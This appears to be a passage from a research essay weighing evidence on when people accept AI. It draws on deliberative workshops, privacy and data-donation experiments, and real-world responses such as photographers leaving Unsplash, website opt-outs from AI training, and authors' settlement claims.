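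Trust allows a fairer comparison, because Nesta measured it in the poll and before and after the workshops. In the poll, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. Among participants, trust rose from 34% to 45% in the Consult workshops and from 46% to 58% in the Magic Notes workshops. Across both sets of workshops, it rose by about 11 points, from about 40% to 51%. Participants don't seem to have been unusually trusting at the start, since their initial level of trust matched the poll's.

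Participants were also less concerned about the risks of each tool than they had been about the risks of AI in general. This doesn't show that they changed their minds, since most people would probably worry less about a note-taker than about AI as a whole even if they were asked about both at the same time.

### Stricter, looser or more specific

A dialogue in Cambridgeshire gives a better idea than Nesta's workshops of whether people's conditions for accepting AI change, because many residents took part twice. Nesta did not measure such changes during its workshops. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, commissioned the dialogue. In November 2025, 95 residents spent five days in an online forum, and 29 of them then attended a workshop. In May 2026, 26 residents returned to examine six local-government projects that ai@cam was supporting.

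Some participants relaxed their conditions as they made them more specific. ai@cam's *Public dialogue on AI in local government* reports that many participants first said AI should never make a final decision. After further discussion, some groups limited the rule to decisions that directly affect people's lives. They could imagine letting AI grade a pothole and send out a repair team.

Other conditions had become stricter by May. In ai@cam's *AI in Local Government* (2026), participants were more concerned about energy, water and entry-level jobs. Some wanted councils to consider whether AI was needed before using it to replace work that people already did well. But details about a project could reassure them. Many assumed that any council AI would resemble ChatGPT, and were surprised to learn that a tool for reading maps in planning applications used little energy and was less likely to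 make things up. They also cared that planning staff remained responsible for the maps.

A few red lines may be less firm than they sound. In November, participants said councils shouldn't use AI for surveillance or use people's data without their consent. But in May, there was great enthusiasm for a project to find illegally dumped rubbish with cameras on bin lorries, and participants suggested reporting illegally parked cars too. Several objected to filming people without consent, so the enthusiasts and the objectors may have been different people. The report on the dialogue doesn't give the number in each group.

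A Norwegian deliberative poll from 2022 has the numbers that the Cambridge dialogue lacks, but it measured support, not conditions. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, studied three uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, whom to parole, and which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work. They compared 118 people who deliberated with 89 who only answered the questions. Average support on a seven-point scale changed as follows:

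| Use | Deliberated | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.3 → 5.2 | 4.0 → 4.1 |
| Settling refugees | 4.3 → 5.2 | 4.2 → 4.3 |
| Parole | 3.6 → 4.5 | 3.5 → 3.4 |

Support rose by 0.85 to 1 point more among those who deliberated, and for parole the average moved from mild opposition to mild support. The Cambridge participants wanted a human for this kind of decision, but the two results are compatible because the Norwegian question was about using AI in parole decisions, and a human could still make the final decision.

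Acceptance depended on more specific conditions at Stanford University's forum on AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in the forum, which Meta, Microsoft and four other companies backed. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks, but were more open to it if their privacy was protected or they could approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. The right to approve actions is a good example of a usable condition because developers can build it and users can see whether it is there.

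Juries and assemblies produce lists of rules, which don't show how anyone's views changed. An Irish jury of 24 people met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations on AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jury saw AI as a "defining opportunity" for Ireland, but wanted strong regulation and believed that AI should always work alongside humans. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens agreed on 20 proposals in November 2025, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

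### Who frames the discussion

Organisers and sponsors often want a particular result. Announcing the Magic Notes results, the head of Nesta's team said the process helps people "to overcome initial concerns" and that low public support might be stalling deployment. Staff from Beam and i.AI sat on the project's advisory group, and each developer reviewed the video scripts about its own tool. The information about Magic Notes came mainly from surveys and interviews in council pilots and from tests by Beam's engineers. However, the project's funding came from the Future of Life Institute, not from either developer.

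As a safeguard, Nesta had an independent expert assess each tool, and had another AI expert and its own staff check the scripts for balance. A developer's review can correct mistakes, but it also lets the developer play down weaknesses. Still, the workshops did more than promote the tools, since more than 75% of participants remained concerned about manipulation of Consult after hearing how i.AI planned to prevent it.

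Stanford asked outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, to vet its briefing materials. This is a good defence against slanted information, but it doesn't stop a sponsor from choosing a convenient question. Meta says the forum's guiding questions are how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both presuppose that people will use agents, so someone who wants no agents has to challenge the premise before answering.

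The Cambridge dialogue has a similar problem. ai@cam's *The next phase of the AI conversation* (2026) concludes that people no longer ask whether local government should use AI, only where it is the right tool. But ai@cam had invited residents to discuss how councils should use AI, and had already chosen the six projects. In Nesta's poll, 41% said that AI is dangerous and that the public sector should not use it. The Cambridge participants didn't always accept the premise either. One asked why a system for matching tenants to homes needed AI when a website with search filters could do the job.

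An experiment without any deliberation gives some independent support to Nesta's findings. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, showed 1,102 carers in England one of three versions of a meeting between a social worker and a man or woman called Alex. The figures are the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed:

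| The process... | Human notes | AI notes, checked | AI notes, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave enough information for a fair decision | +39 | +43 | −14 |
| was transparent | +35 | +41 | −20 |
| treated Alex as a person | +53 | +27 | −17 |
| respected Alex's privacy | +53 | +15 | −3 |

Human checking made a very large difference, which suggests that Nesta's participants weren't just repeating what the videos had told them. But even with a check, carers rated AI notes much lower on privacy than human notes. The descriptions didn't mention the social worker asking Alex for permission to record, so the lower ratings may reflect the same concern about consent that came up in Nesta's discussions.

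### Who takes part, and compared with whom

People who spend an evening or a weekend discussing AI may differ from those who don't. In Norway, Arnesen and colleagues drew 24,001 people at random and recruited 207, fewer than 1%. Of those who took part, 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of the whole sample. Weighting the results by age, gender and county barely changed them, but those weights don't correct for education.

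Nesta used a recruitment agency and paid participants £70 to £90, which probably attracted some people with no particular interest in AI. It also chose people with differing knowledge of the subject for the Magic Notes groups. But 62% of those participants lived in London, the North West or the North East, and none gave Wales or Northern Ireland as their home. Defenders of deliberative polls rightly reply that open consultations, where anybody can respond, are even less representative. That is a reasonable argument for preferring panels to consultations, but it doesn't make Nesta's 83% a national figure.

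Experts may also sway a group. People need an expert's help to understand a tool well enough to set sensible conditions for it, but they may adopt the expert's worries or optimism along with the facts. Nesta could estimate part of this effect from its Magic Notes workshops. Only half included a session of questions to an expert, and Nesta assigned people at random among the workshops they could attend, so comparing the two halves would show roughly how much the expert's answers mattered.

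Without a control group, it is hard to tell what caused a change. The 11-point rise in trust might have come from the discussion, the videos, or goodwill towards hosts who had paid people to attend and listened to them. Control groups are practical, since Stanford has used them repeatedly. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes its forum on chatbots with Meta, which had 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* covers a later forum in five countries, with about 900 participants and 1,000 controls. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, the American control group (273 people) was larger than the group that deliberated (202).

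The answers of Norway's control group hardly changed, so answering the same questions twice doesn't seem to raise support by itself. But the people who deliberated also read a briefing and heard experts, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these from the effect of discussion. A third group that received only the briefing would help. If support rose just as much in that group, a government could win the same approval by distributing a good briefing, and the main reason to hold discussions would be to learn what conditions people come up with when they talk to each other.

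## Experiments that put a decision behind the answer

People give nothing up when they approve of an AI tool in a workshop or a poll. In some experiments, participants have to hand over data, turn down money or stake their earnings on an algorithm, or at least believe they are doing so. As in choice experiments, the researchers vary the terms at random. Most of these experiments are about privacy rather than AI, but a recent Swiss one asked people to donate their chatbot conversations for AI training.

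### Donating conversations to a Swiss chatbot

For *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) built a chatbot that answers questions about upcoming Swiss ballots. It ran on Apertus, an open-source language model from the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. In January and February 2026, Swiss residents asked it at least two questions and then decided whether to donate their anonymised conversation to train an open-source model. Such questions can reveal political views, which Swiss law treats as sensitive.

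Everyone read a short text on how the researchers would use the data. Some also saw a label, modelled on food labels, that summarised who had built the model, its data sources and its privacy protection. Others got a control panel for choosing how much of the conversation to share, for what purposes, and where and for how long to store it. A fourth group got both.

| Group | Donated | Rate |
|---|---|---|
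| Text only | 45 of 50 | 90.0% |
| Label | 48 of 53 | 90.6% |
| Control panel | 42 of 45 | 93.3% |
| Label and control panel | 53 of 57 | 93.0% |
| All | 188 of 205 | 91.7% |

Neither the label nor the panel had a statistically significant effect on donation. But the 102 people with the panel had to fill in every setting before they could donate or decline, and many set limits: 67.6% allowed academic use only, 59.8% wanted their data deleted once it had served the research purpose, and 47.1% wanted it kept on Swiss servers. These figures include seven people who then declined, so at least 62 of the 95 donors chose academic use only. 73.5% chose to share the full conversation when they could have shared only its topics, so most people didn't simply pick the strictest setting each time.

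Conditions therefore affected how people let their data be used more than whether they donated it. In the groups without the panel, 93 of 103 people donated even though they couldn't limit the use of their data. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, about two-thirds of those 103 would probably have restricted their data to academic use if the website had let them, so many of the donations probably only look unconditional.

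The reasons people gave also depended on what they had just seen. Of the 120 who said what had mattered most to them, 21.7% mentioned improving AI and 17.5% mentioned democracy or a civic purpose. Among those who had seen only the panel, 37% mentioned control or choice, compared with about 10% or fewer in every other group. Each group had only 27 to 34 answers, but this difference is what Zaller and Feldman's theory of survey answers would predict, since the panel had just made people think about control.

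### Did the label and the panel really have no effect?

Nine in ten people donated with neither the label nor the panel, which left little room for an increase. Wildemann and Ambach's conclusion that the label and the panel made no difference to donation is therefore too strong. Of the people without the panel, 10 declined, compared with 7 of those who had it.

The odds of donating (the number of donors divided by the number of refusers) were 1.46 times as high with the panel, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 4.00. About 90% donated without the panel, so the results are compatible with anything from a fall to 83% to a rise to 97%. If the panel halved the number of refusals, an experiment of this size would have about a one in four chance of finding a significant effect. A four in five chance would have required roughly 870 people.

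The paper also relies on Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the panel, the data favoured "no effect" by a factor of about 8. But the alternative hypothesis treated every donation rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely in each group, which implies an average gap of 33 percentage points between two groups. The data clearly favour no gap over one that large. They are much less informative about a gap of five points, the most anyone could reasonably have expected when 90% of the panel were donating anyway.

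The label also failed to make people feel better informed. On a six-point scale, people who saw it rated how informed they felt at 4.83 on average, compared with 4.67 for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps the short text had already told them enough, or they skimmed the label. Either way, the experiment hardly tested transparency. The panel did make people feel more in control, raising the average from 4.35 to 4.84. However, perceived risk was highest among people who saw only the panel (3.41) and lowest among those who saw only the text (2.73). This may also be chance, or being asked where to store their data may have made people wonder what might happen to it.

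A bigger limitation is that every group got good terms. The data was anonymised, the model was open-source, and the project was academic, Swiss and non-commercial. Some participants may have insisted on one of these conditions, but the experiment couldn't show it because no group had to do without them. It tested whether extra transparency and control help when people already trust a project, so it provides little evidence about whether they would donate to a company that offered neither. The preference for academic use suggests that many would hesitate. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* supports this, finding that people are reluctant to share data when they are thinking about its resale, and that concern about more parties having access doesn't explain their reluctance. Artists who would take no payment but objected to companies profiting seem to have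 felt something similar.

Convenience recruitment doesn't explain the high overall donation rate. About half of the participants came through LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts and may have wanted to help, but 92.9% of those from a commercial panel, who received three Swiss francs, also donated. The sample may still be more willing to donate than the Swiss public, since nearly half had a university degree, and better-educated and younger people donated more often. The results also exclude 79 people who quit before finishing. Quitting didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who dislike giving data to researchers may also be less likely to finish a survey for them.

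The donation was simulated, and the researchers didn't store anyone's conversation. Participants learned this only at the end, so their decisions are better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question. But the stakes were low, since participants were giving away two or three questions about a ballot, and a sixth of those who explained their decision said the data wasn't personal. Donating a year of conversations about health, money and relationships would be a much harder test. The simulation also couldn't show how many donors would later have withdrawn.

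### Two dollars for a name

Payment is easier to test, because researchers can offer people real money for their data. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, did this with 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. The women could have a $10 gift card that kept their names separate from their purchases, or a $12 card that let the researchers link the two. A small control group had a different choice, to check that people were paying attention. For everyone else the price of anonymity was $2, but the researchers varied how the choice began:

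| Starting position | Ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Held the $10 card and could swap it | 52.1% |
| Held no card, read about the $10 card first | 42.2% |
| Held no card, read about the $12 card first | 26.7% |
| Held the $12 card and could swap it | 9.7% |

Women who started with the anonymous card were five times as likely to end up with it as women who started with the other card. Swapping was easy, since both cards were within arm's reach. Everyone had to tick a box for the card they wanted, so nobody could keep a card by doing nothing, as people can with a true default. The order in which women read about the cards had a weaker and only marginally significant effect.

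Half of the shoppers in the first row wouldn't sell their data for $2, and nine in ten in the last row wouldn't pay $2 to protect it, so neither figure alone gives the value of privacy. Acquisti and colleagues estimate that the women valued privacy about 5.5 times as highly when they had to give it up as when they had to buy it, compared with an average ratio of 2.9 for ordinary goods in earlier studies. The estimate is rough because it assumes that every woman valued her privacy at either nothing or exactly $2, but the difference in behaviour doesn't depend on that assumption.

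Users who must pay an AI company not to train on their conversations are in the position of the women holding the $12 card, while users whose conversations are used only if they agree to sell them are in the position of the women holding the $10 card. In Zou's model, the estimate for avoiding training, $2.97 a month, is both the most that users would pay for privacy and the least they would accept to give it up. The gift card results suggest that users might want considerably more than that to give up privacy they already had.

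Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, offered 357 Americans, who started with neither option, a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let a website publish their name and favourite Starbucks drink. In the group with no extra charges, 32% of those who decided immediately took the private voucher. In the mall experiment, 36% of the women who started without a card chose anonymity. About a third of these groups therefore gave up $2 for privacy, even though the information was fairly harmless.

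### Paying to find out more

Cofone also let people postpone the decision for a week, until an email told them more about the website. Everyone received their voucher at the same time, regardless of when they decided. Waiting reduced the value of either voucher by $1 for one group, and deciding immediately reduced it by $1 for another.

| | Private voucher now | Public voucher now | Decide later |
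|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding now costs $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that people mostly want to keep their options open, because they are uncertain what will happen to their data. His main evidence is the 61% who waited, but they earned an extra dollar for little more than answering an email, so many of them probably waited only for the money.

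The 14% who gave up a dollar to wait are better evidence that some people want information before they consent. But they were only 17 people, and 12 others gave up a dollar to take the private voucher immediately. When waiting was free, 53% still agreed to let the website publish their names before learning what it would look like. This suggests that transparency was not a necessary condition for most people, though they might have been more careful with their medical records.

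### Pizza, wallets and the order of a list

A larger experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested how easily people give up privacy. All 4,494 undergraduates could receive some Bitcoin, and more than 3,000 took part. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2018), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, asked these participants for their closest friends' email addresses and offered half the students pizza in return. The share who protected their friends by giving only invalid addresses was 5.3% without the pizza offer and 2.5% with it.

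Athey and colleagues report a 54% decrease in the share of students who gave no valid address, which is correct but makes the pizza's effect sound larger than it was. About 95% of students gave at least one valid address without being offered pizza, and the offer changed the behaviour of roughly 3 in every 100. The effect was similar whether students had expressed more concern about privacy or less, though with so few refusals a difference would have been hard to detect. The addresses belonged to the students' friends, who had no say in whether they were shared.

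The students then chose a digital wallet to hold their Bitcoin. The wallets differed in how much they hid transactions from the public, from an intermediary such as the wallet's provider, and from the government. The researchers listed the wallets in random order and gave half of the students extra information about the trade-offs. These are the percentages who chose the wallet that best protected each kind of privacy, calculated from the published regression results:

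| Privacy from | Best wallet first | First, with extra information | Not first | Not first, with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 73% | 82% | 56% | 74% |
| The intermediary | 38% | 19% | 19% | 12% |
| The government | 9% | 15% | 7% | 9% |

Students who weren't given the extra information were half as likely to choose the wallet that best kept transactions private from the intermediary when it wasn't listed first. A student who insisted on that privacy would have read further down the list, so at least some of them must have had only a weak preference for it or not known how to act on their preference.

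*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026), the newer version of the paper by Athey, Catalini and colleagues, concludes that more information doesn't stop people from going against their stated preferences. In the 2018 figures, however, information had large effects in different directions. More students protected themselves from the public and, when the best wallet was listed first, from the government, while fewer protected themselves from the intermediary. Presumably they learned that no wallet offered every protection and gave up the one that mattered least to them. Disclosure about AI could work the same way. If a company explains that one plan trains on conversations and another lets staff read them, users may make better choices without becoming more cautious overall.

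In another part of the experiment, some students read a description of email encryption that had nothing to do with the privacy of their Bitcoin. Athey and colleagues list among their main findings that such irrelevant reassurance makes people less likely to avoid surveillance, but the effect in the 2018 results is small and uncertain. The share of students who avoided surveillance fell from 88% to 85% for surveillance by the government and from 69% to 66% for surveillance by the intermediary. Neither drop was significant at the usual 5% level.

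More recent evidence shows how much the layout of a choice matters. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied the banners that ask website visitors to accept cookies, the small files that sites use to track them. When the design didn't push visitors either way, they accepted all cookies more than half the time. Putting an option behind extra clicks led many visitors to choose one that was easier to reach. Many others closed the banner without choosing, so the default applied. A company could make consent to AI training look much more or less popular by putting one option behind extra clicks.

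The MIT experiment, unlike Zou's survey of AI users, assigned information at random. Its mixed results are a reason not to expect too much from information alone.

### Algorithms that people can adjust

Control can change whether people use an algorithm at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) gave participants an incentive to forecast accurately and let them use either their own forecasts or those of an algorithm built by experts. Algorithms like this consistently outperform human forecasters, but people often stop using them after learning that they make mistakes, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Participants who rejected the algorithm acted against their incentive, because they could expect to make worse forecasts.

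Some participants had to take the algorithm's forecasts as they were, and others could modify them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and that they performed better as a result. In all three studies, the preference for an adjustable algorithm held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes participants could make.

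The results clearly show conditional acceptance in behaviour. Some people used the algorithm without being able to adjust it, while others would use it only if they could adjust it, and a little control was enough for them. The results don't show who was in the second group, because that would require each participant to face both versions, but the evidence that the group exists doesn't depend on what people said about themselves.

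The Swiss panel had no such effect on the decision to donate, perhaps because few participants had the problem it addressed. Most were ready to donate anyway, and many didn't consider a few questions about a ballot personal. By contrast, people who have just learned that an algorithm makes mistakes have an obvious reason to want to correct it.

People may want some say in a decision without needing much, as the choice experiments on permits and courts also suggested. That is convenient for developers, because a slider that changes a forecast slightly is cheap to build. In these studies, the algorithm was better than the people using it, so anything that persuaded them to rely on it helped them. But the same slider might also persuade people to rely on an algorithm that is worse than they are, and a small adjustment can't fix a large error. Researchers could test this by giving some participants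 a deliberately poor algorithm and seeing whether being able to adjust it slightly still persuades them to rely on it.

The participants also had more control than many people affected by AI, because they used the algorithm themselves and could overrule it before its mistakes affected them. A job applicant or a prisoner seeking parole usually cannot adjust the result, and any power to do so belongs to the employer or the judge. Making an algorithm adjustable might therefore make officials more willing to use it without making it more acceptable to the people it assesses.

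## What people do when AI is trained and deployed

Researchers make sure that participants in an experiment know there is a decision to make, but outside the laboratory people often don't know. A company may train a model on a woman's photographs without telling her, or on her conversations because she overlooked a setting. To infer from her behaviour the conditions on which she would accept AI, researchers need to know what happens if she does nothing, what she must do or give up to refuse, what alternatives she has and what she knows.

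### Photographers on Unsplash

In 2020, Unsplash, one of the largest websites for free stock photographs, released a dataset of 25,000 pictures for training commercial AI systems. Alexander Staub, Christian Peukert and three colleagues studied how the photographers reacted, and Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* summarises their results.

The researchers compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with photographers whose pictures weren't. Looking only at the first group would have been misleading, because uploads can fall for many reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose photographers in both groups upload 10 pictures a month before the release, and afterwards the excluded ones upload 8 and the included ones 4.8. The fall from 10 to 8 would presumably have happened anyway, so the effect of inclusion is the difference between 8 and 4.8, a 40% reduction.

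The real gap was also around 40%. Photographers whose pictures were in the dataset were significantly more likely to leave Unsplash, and those who stayed uploaded far fewer pictures. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors, and people with more pictures in the dataset reacted more strongly than those with fewer.

This comparison works only if inclusion in the dataset had little to do with what the photographers were going to do next. Unsplash compiled the dataset, so photographers didn't sort themselves into the two groups by their views on AI, and both groups had behaved similarly before the release. Inclusion was therefore close to arbitrary, but not fully random, because a photographer with 500 pictures on the site was presumably more likely to have one included than a photographer with five. Prolific photographers may also differ in other ways, such as how soon they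 lose interest in a website. The groups' similar behaviour before the release makes such differences less of a concern but doesn't rule them out.

The photographers' reasons for reacting are less certain, because the researchers didn't ask them and we don't know how many realised that their pictures were in the dataset. The reaction grew stronger after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available, perhaps because photographers were becoming aware of what training could lead to. But competition might also have discouraged them. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* found that illustrators on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, uploaded less after the launch of an image generator, partly because their pictures got less attention. Competition can't easily explain the whole Unsplash result, since photographers whose pictures weren't in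 the dataset faced it too. It could explain why the reaction grew stronger if the dataset contained more of the kinds of pictures that AI imitates best.

The photographers had been giving their pictures away, so a simple wish to be paid for every use can't have driven them. Included photographers were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that explicitly keeps pictures out of AI training. This hints at their conditions, but some may have joined for the protection and others for the income. If Unsplash had offered the same protection without payment, the number who accepted would have shown how much control mattered by itself.

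Many photographers also post on Instagram, where the researchers found no significant change in activity. So the photographers don't seem to have moved their new work there, though they may have moved it elsewhere or stopped publishing it. Leaving Unsplash would have lost them an audience without removing their pictures from the copies of the dataset that developers already had, so they could only withhold new work. The researchers estimate that the release reduced the variety of new pictures on Unsplash by around 4% over three years. A developer that ignores people's conditions may therefore have poorer training data later.

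### Who opts a website out

Website owners in the European Union can more directly refuse the use of their content for AI training. EU law lets companies collect website content for this purpose unless the rightsholder opts out in a machine-readable form. This is usually a line in robots.txt, a file with instructions for the programs that collect web pages. These files are public, so researchers can count the opt-outs.

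Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites in October 2026. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. It would be easy to conclude that Czechs are more protective of their work, but most of the difference comes from the companies that provide the websites' software:

| Provider | What the owner must do to opt out | Share of its sites that opt out |
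|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (online shops in Poland) | Nothing | 95% |
| Shoptet (online shops in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary) | Nothing | 60% to 67% |
| Cloudflare (web infrastructure) | Switch on a robots.txt that Cloudflare manages | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| Squarespace (website builder) | Select a setting | 0.2% |

Any differences between owners who choose Shoptet and those who choose Squarespace are too small to explain this. Archived files show that Shoptet's opt-out line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026, and 23 owners are unlikely to have changed their minds about AI in the same few weeks. Without Shoptet's default, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to Germany's.

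Few owners seem to have used Shoptet's setting to invite training either, since only about 1% of the shops had a line permitting every use. The rest had no line, and the files can't show whether their owners had removed it. Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent", because a company sets the signal for owners who may not know it exists.

Refusals are much more common among popular sites. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31% opted out. Lawenda also cites a finding that 48% of leading news sites in ten countries had blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. Large publishers have content that AI companies want and staff who know about robots.txt. A small shop owner may never have heard of the file, or may worry that blocking AI will make her shop harder to find. A robots.txt file can block training and still allow search, as Shoptet's default does, but many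 block both. So Germany's 0.70% opt-out rate is not evidence that the other 99% of owners accept training.

The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because Lawenda took the addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that largely misses sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of all Slovak addresses, 4.30% of the reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the list from Common Crawl. Even a perfect count would measure only the choices of website owners, who often don't own the rights to what they publish, so a magazine leaving its site open doesn't mean its short-story writers have agreed.

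### Chats and posts

Most people who use chatbots face the opposite default from Shoptet's customers. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* found that all six developers it examined train on users' chats unless users object, and that some offer no way to object. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used to be an exception, training on chats only if users had enabled a setting. In August 2025, it changed its policy so that it could train on them unless users disabled the setting (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Ignoring the setting, which had counted as refusal, now counted as consent. For users who missed the change, Anthropic would also keep data for five years instead of 30 days, according to the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026).

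AI companies know how many of their users opt out of training, but public figures are hard to find, so the next best evidence is what users report. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each person saw four of nine privacy controls. Of those shown the training opt-out, 14% said they had used it in such conversations, while 46% of those shown the option to delete a conversation said they had done so.

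These users had unusually good reasons to refuse, since they were telling a company about their anxiety, depression or relationships. Refusing is free with most chatbots and takes little effort once a user knows where the setting is. But the 14% is not a reliable measure of how many people object, because many participants didn't understand the control. One didn't know whether her chats would train only her own chatbot or everyone's. Another 24 people understood it and disliked giving away valuable data for nothing. About one in six participants thought no control could really protect them, which would give them little reason to look for the setting even if they strongly objected.

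Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made refusal harder when it began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025. The Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *Meta plans to use Facebook and Instagram data to train artificial intelligence* (2025) warned people that Meta would assume they had agreed if they did nothing. PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram AI tagging tool* reports a study in which objecting took eight actions on each platform. Users had to object separately for each unlinked account, according to the Hamburg data protection authority, and an objection didn't cover pictures of them that other people had posted. RPTU's *Missed the meta AI deadline?* explains that Germans who objected after 26 May could protect only their new posts.

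Noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports a survey from that summer, in which the Gallup Institute questioned 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Almost three-quarters had heard of the plan, but only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. Another 66% did not, according to MLex's *Meta’s AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025). Noyb is a privacy group that disputes the legality of Meta's plan, so the wording of the questions deserves some suspicion. Still, a default that counts everyone who doesn't object as willing would overstate acceptance in a population like this one.

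We would need the number of objections to know how many of the 66% acted on their view. Some will have missed their chance. Decision Marketing's *Only 7% of Meta users agree with AI data grab policy* reports that only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notice in the app and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Others may have disliked the plan, but not enough to spend ten minutes on a form. Users could also leave, but a person who leaves Instagram loses touch with friends who stay. The behaviour of the people who objected is the easiest to interpret, because they had to find out about the plan and then do something about it.

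### Authors who are offered money

In November 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal to license their books for AI training. According to *The Decoder*'s article *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books*, the AI company was Microsoft, which would pay $5,000 per book for three years of training rights, and the author would get half. Authors were free to decline, and doing nothing counted as refusal.

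The share of authors who accepted would be among the best evidence on whether payment is enough to make creators agree, because authors knew the use, the price and the duration, and could not agree by accident. No acceptance rate seems to be public, and one would be hard to interpret. Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024) reports that an association of literary agents urged caution, reminding members how quickly an early royalty for e-books had become the industry standard. An author who took that advice might refuse $2,500 because she expected a better offer later, and an acceptance rate would not distinguish her from an author who would never license her work at any price.

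The Anthropic settlement had an extremely high claim rate. Authors and publishers had sued the company for downloading books from two collections of allegedly pirated copies. Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before costs, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* reports claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works, or 91.3%. The claim rate in a typical class action is around 10%.

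The judge had allowed the authors to sue as a group only over piracy, as the Authors Guild explains, so those claims weren't about AI training and don't show agreement to it. According to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*, the settlement covers past conduct up to 25 August 2025 and gives Anthropic no release for future training.

The settlement also gave the most determined opponent of AI training as much reason to claim as an author who was happy for Anthropic to train on everything she wrote. Anthropic had already copied the books, and turning down the money wouldn't have undone that or punished the company. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that after legal costs, the whole fund goes to claimants however few there are, so an unclaimed share would have gone to other authors and publishers. An author who did nothing would generally have lost both her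 payment and her right to sue over the piracy.

Authors who wanted to refuse had to opt out of the settlement. Opt-outs covered under 0.5% of works, according to AI Law Wiki, a weaker source than the court's own records. Opting out didn't necessarily express a principle either. Several authors who opted out then sued Anthropic and other AI companies for damages that a jury would set for each of them, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). They may have wanted a public ruling, more money or both.

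The claims do show that almost everyone with a right to the money was willing to take it when the sum was large and the procedure was manageable. Counts taken before the deadline of 30 March 2026 would have badly underestimated authors' interest in payment. By the end of October 2025, claims covered only 12.2% of works, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows AI lawsuits. A court filing 11 days before the deadline put the figure at 54%. The lawyers had also designed the process to produce a high claims rate, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025). Meta had no such reason to encourage objections.

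The comparison with surveys of authors is also limited because the 91.3% is a share of works, and either an author or her publisher could file a claim. A single publisher with thousands of titles could change the rate a lot without any author making a decision.

### Using AI while asking for rules

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, while people tell pollsters they want rules for AI. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in spring 2025, and Kwesi and colleagues cite a later figure of over 800 million. Americans did not become less worried in the meantime. In Pew's polls, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025 and 52% were in June 2026, while Navigator found growing support for regulation.

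Most of the frequent users in Navigator's poll wanted more regulation, but they were using AI without it. One reading is that the demand for rules is insincere. A weaker reading, which must be partly right, is that many people don't make rules a condition of using AI. These users didn't, though they might still want rules to be a condition of companies releasing it.

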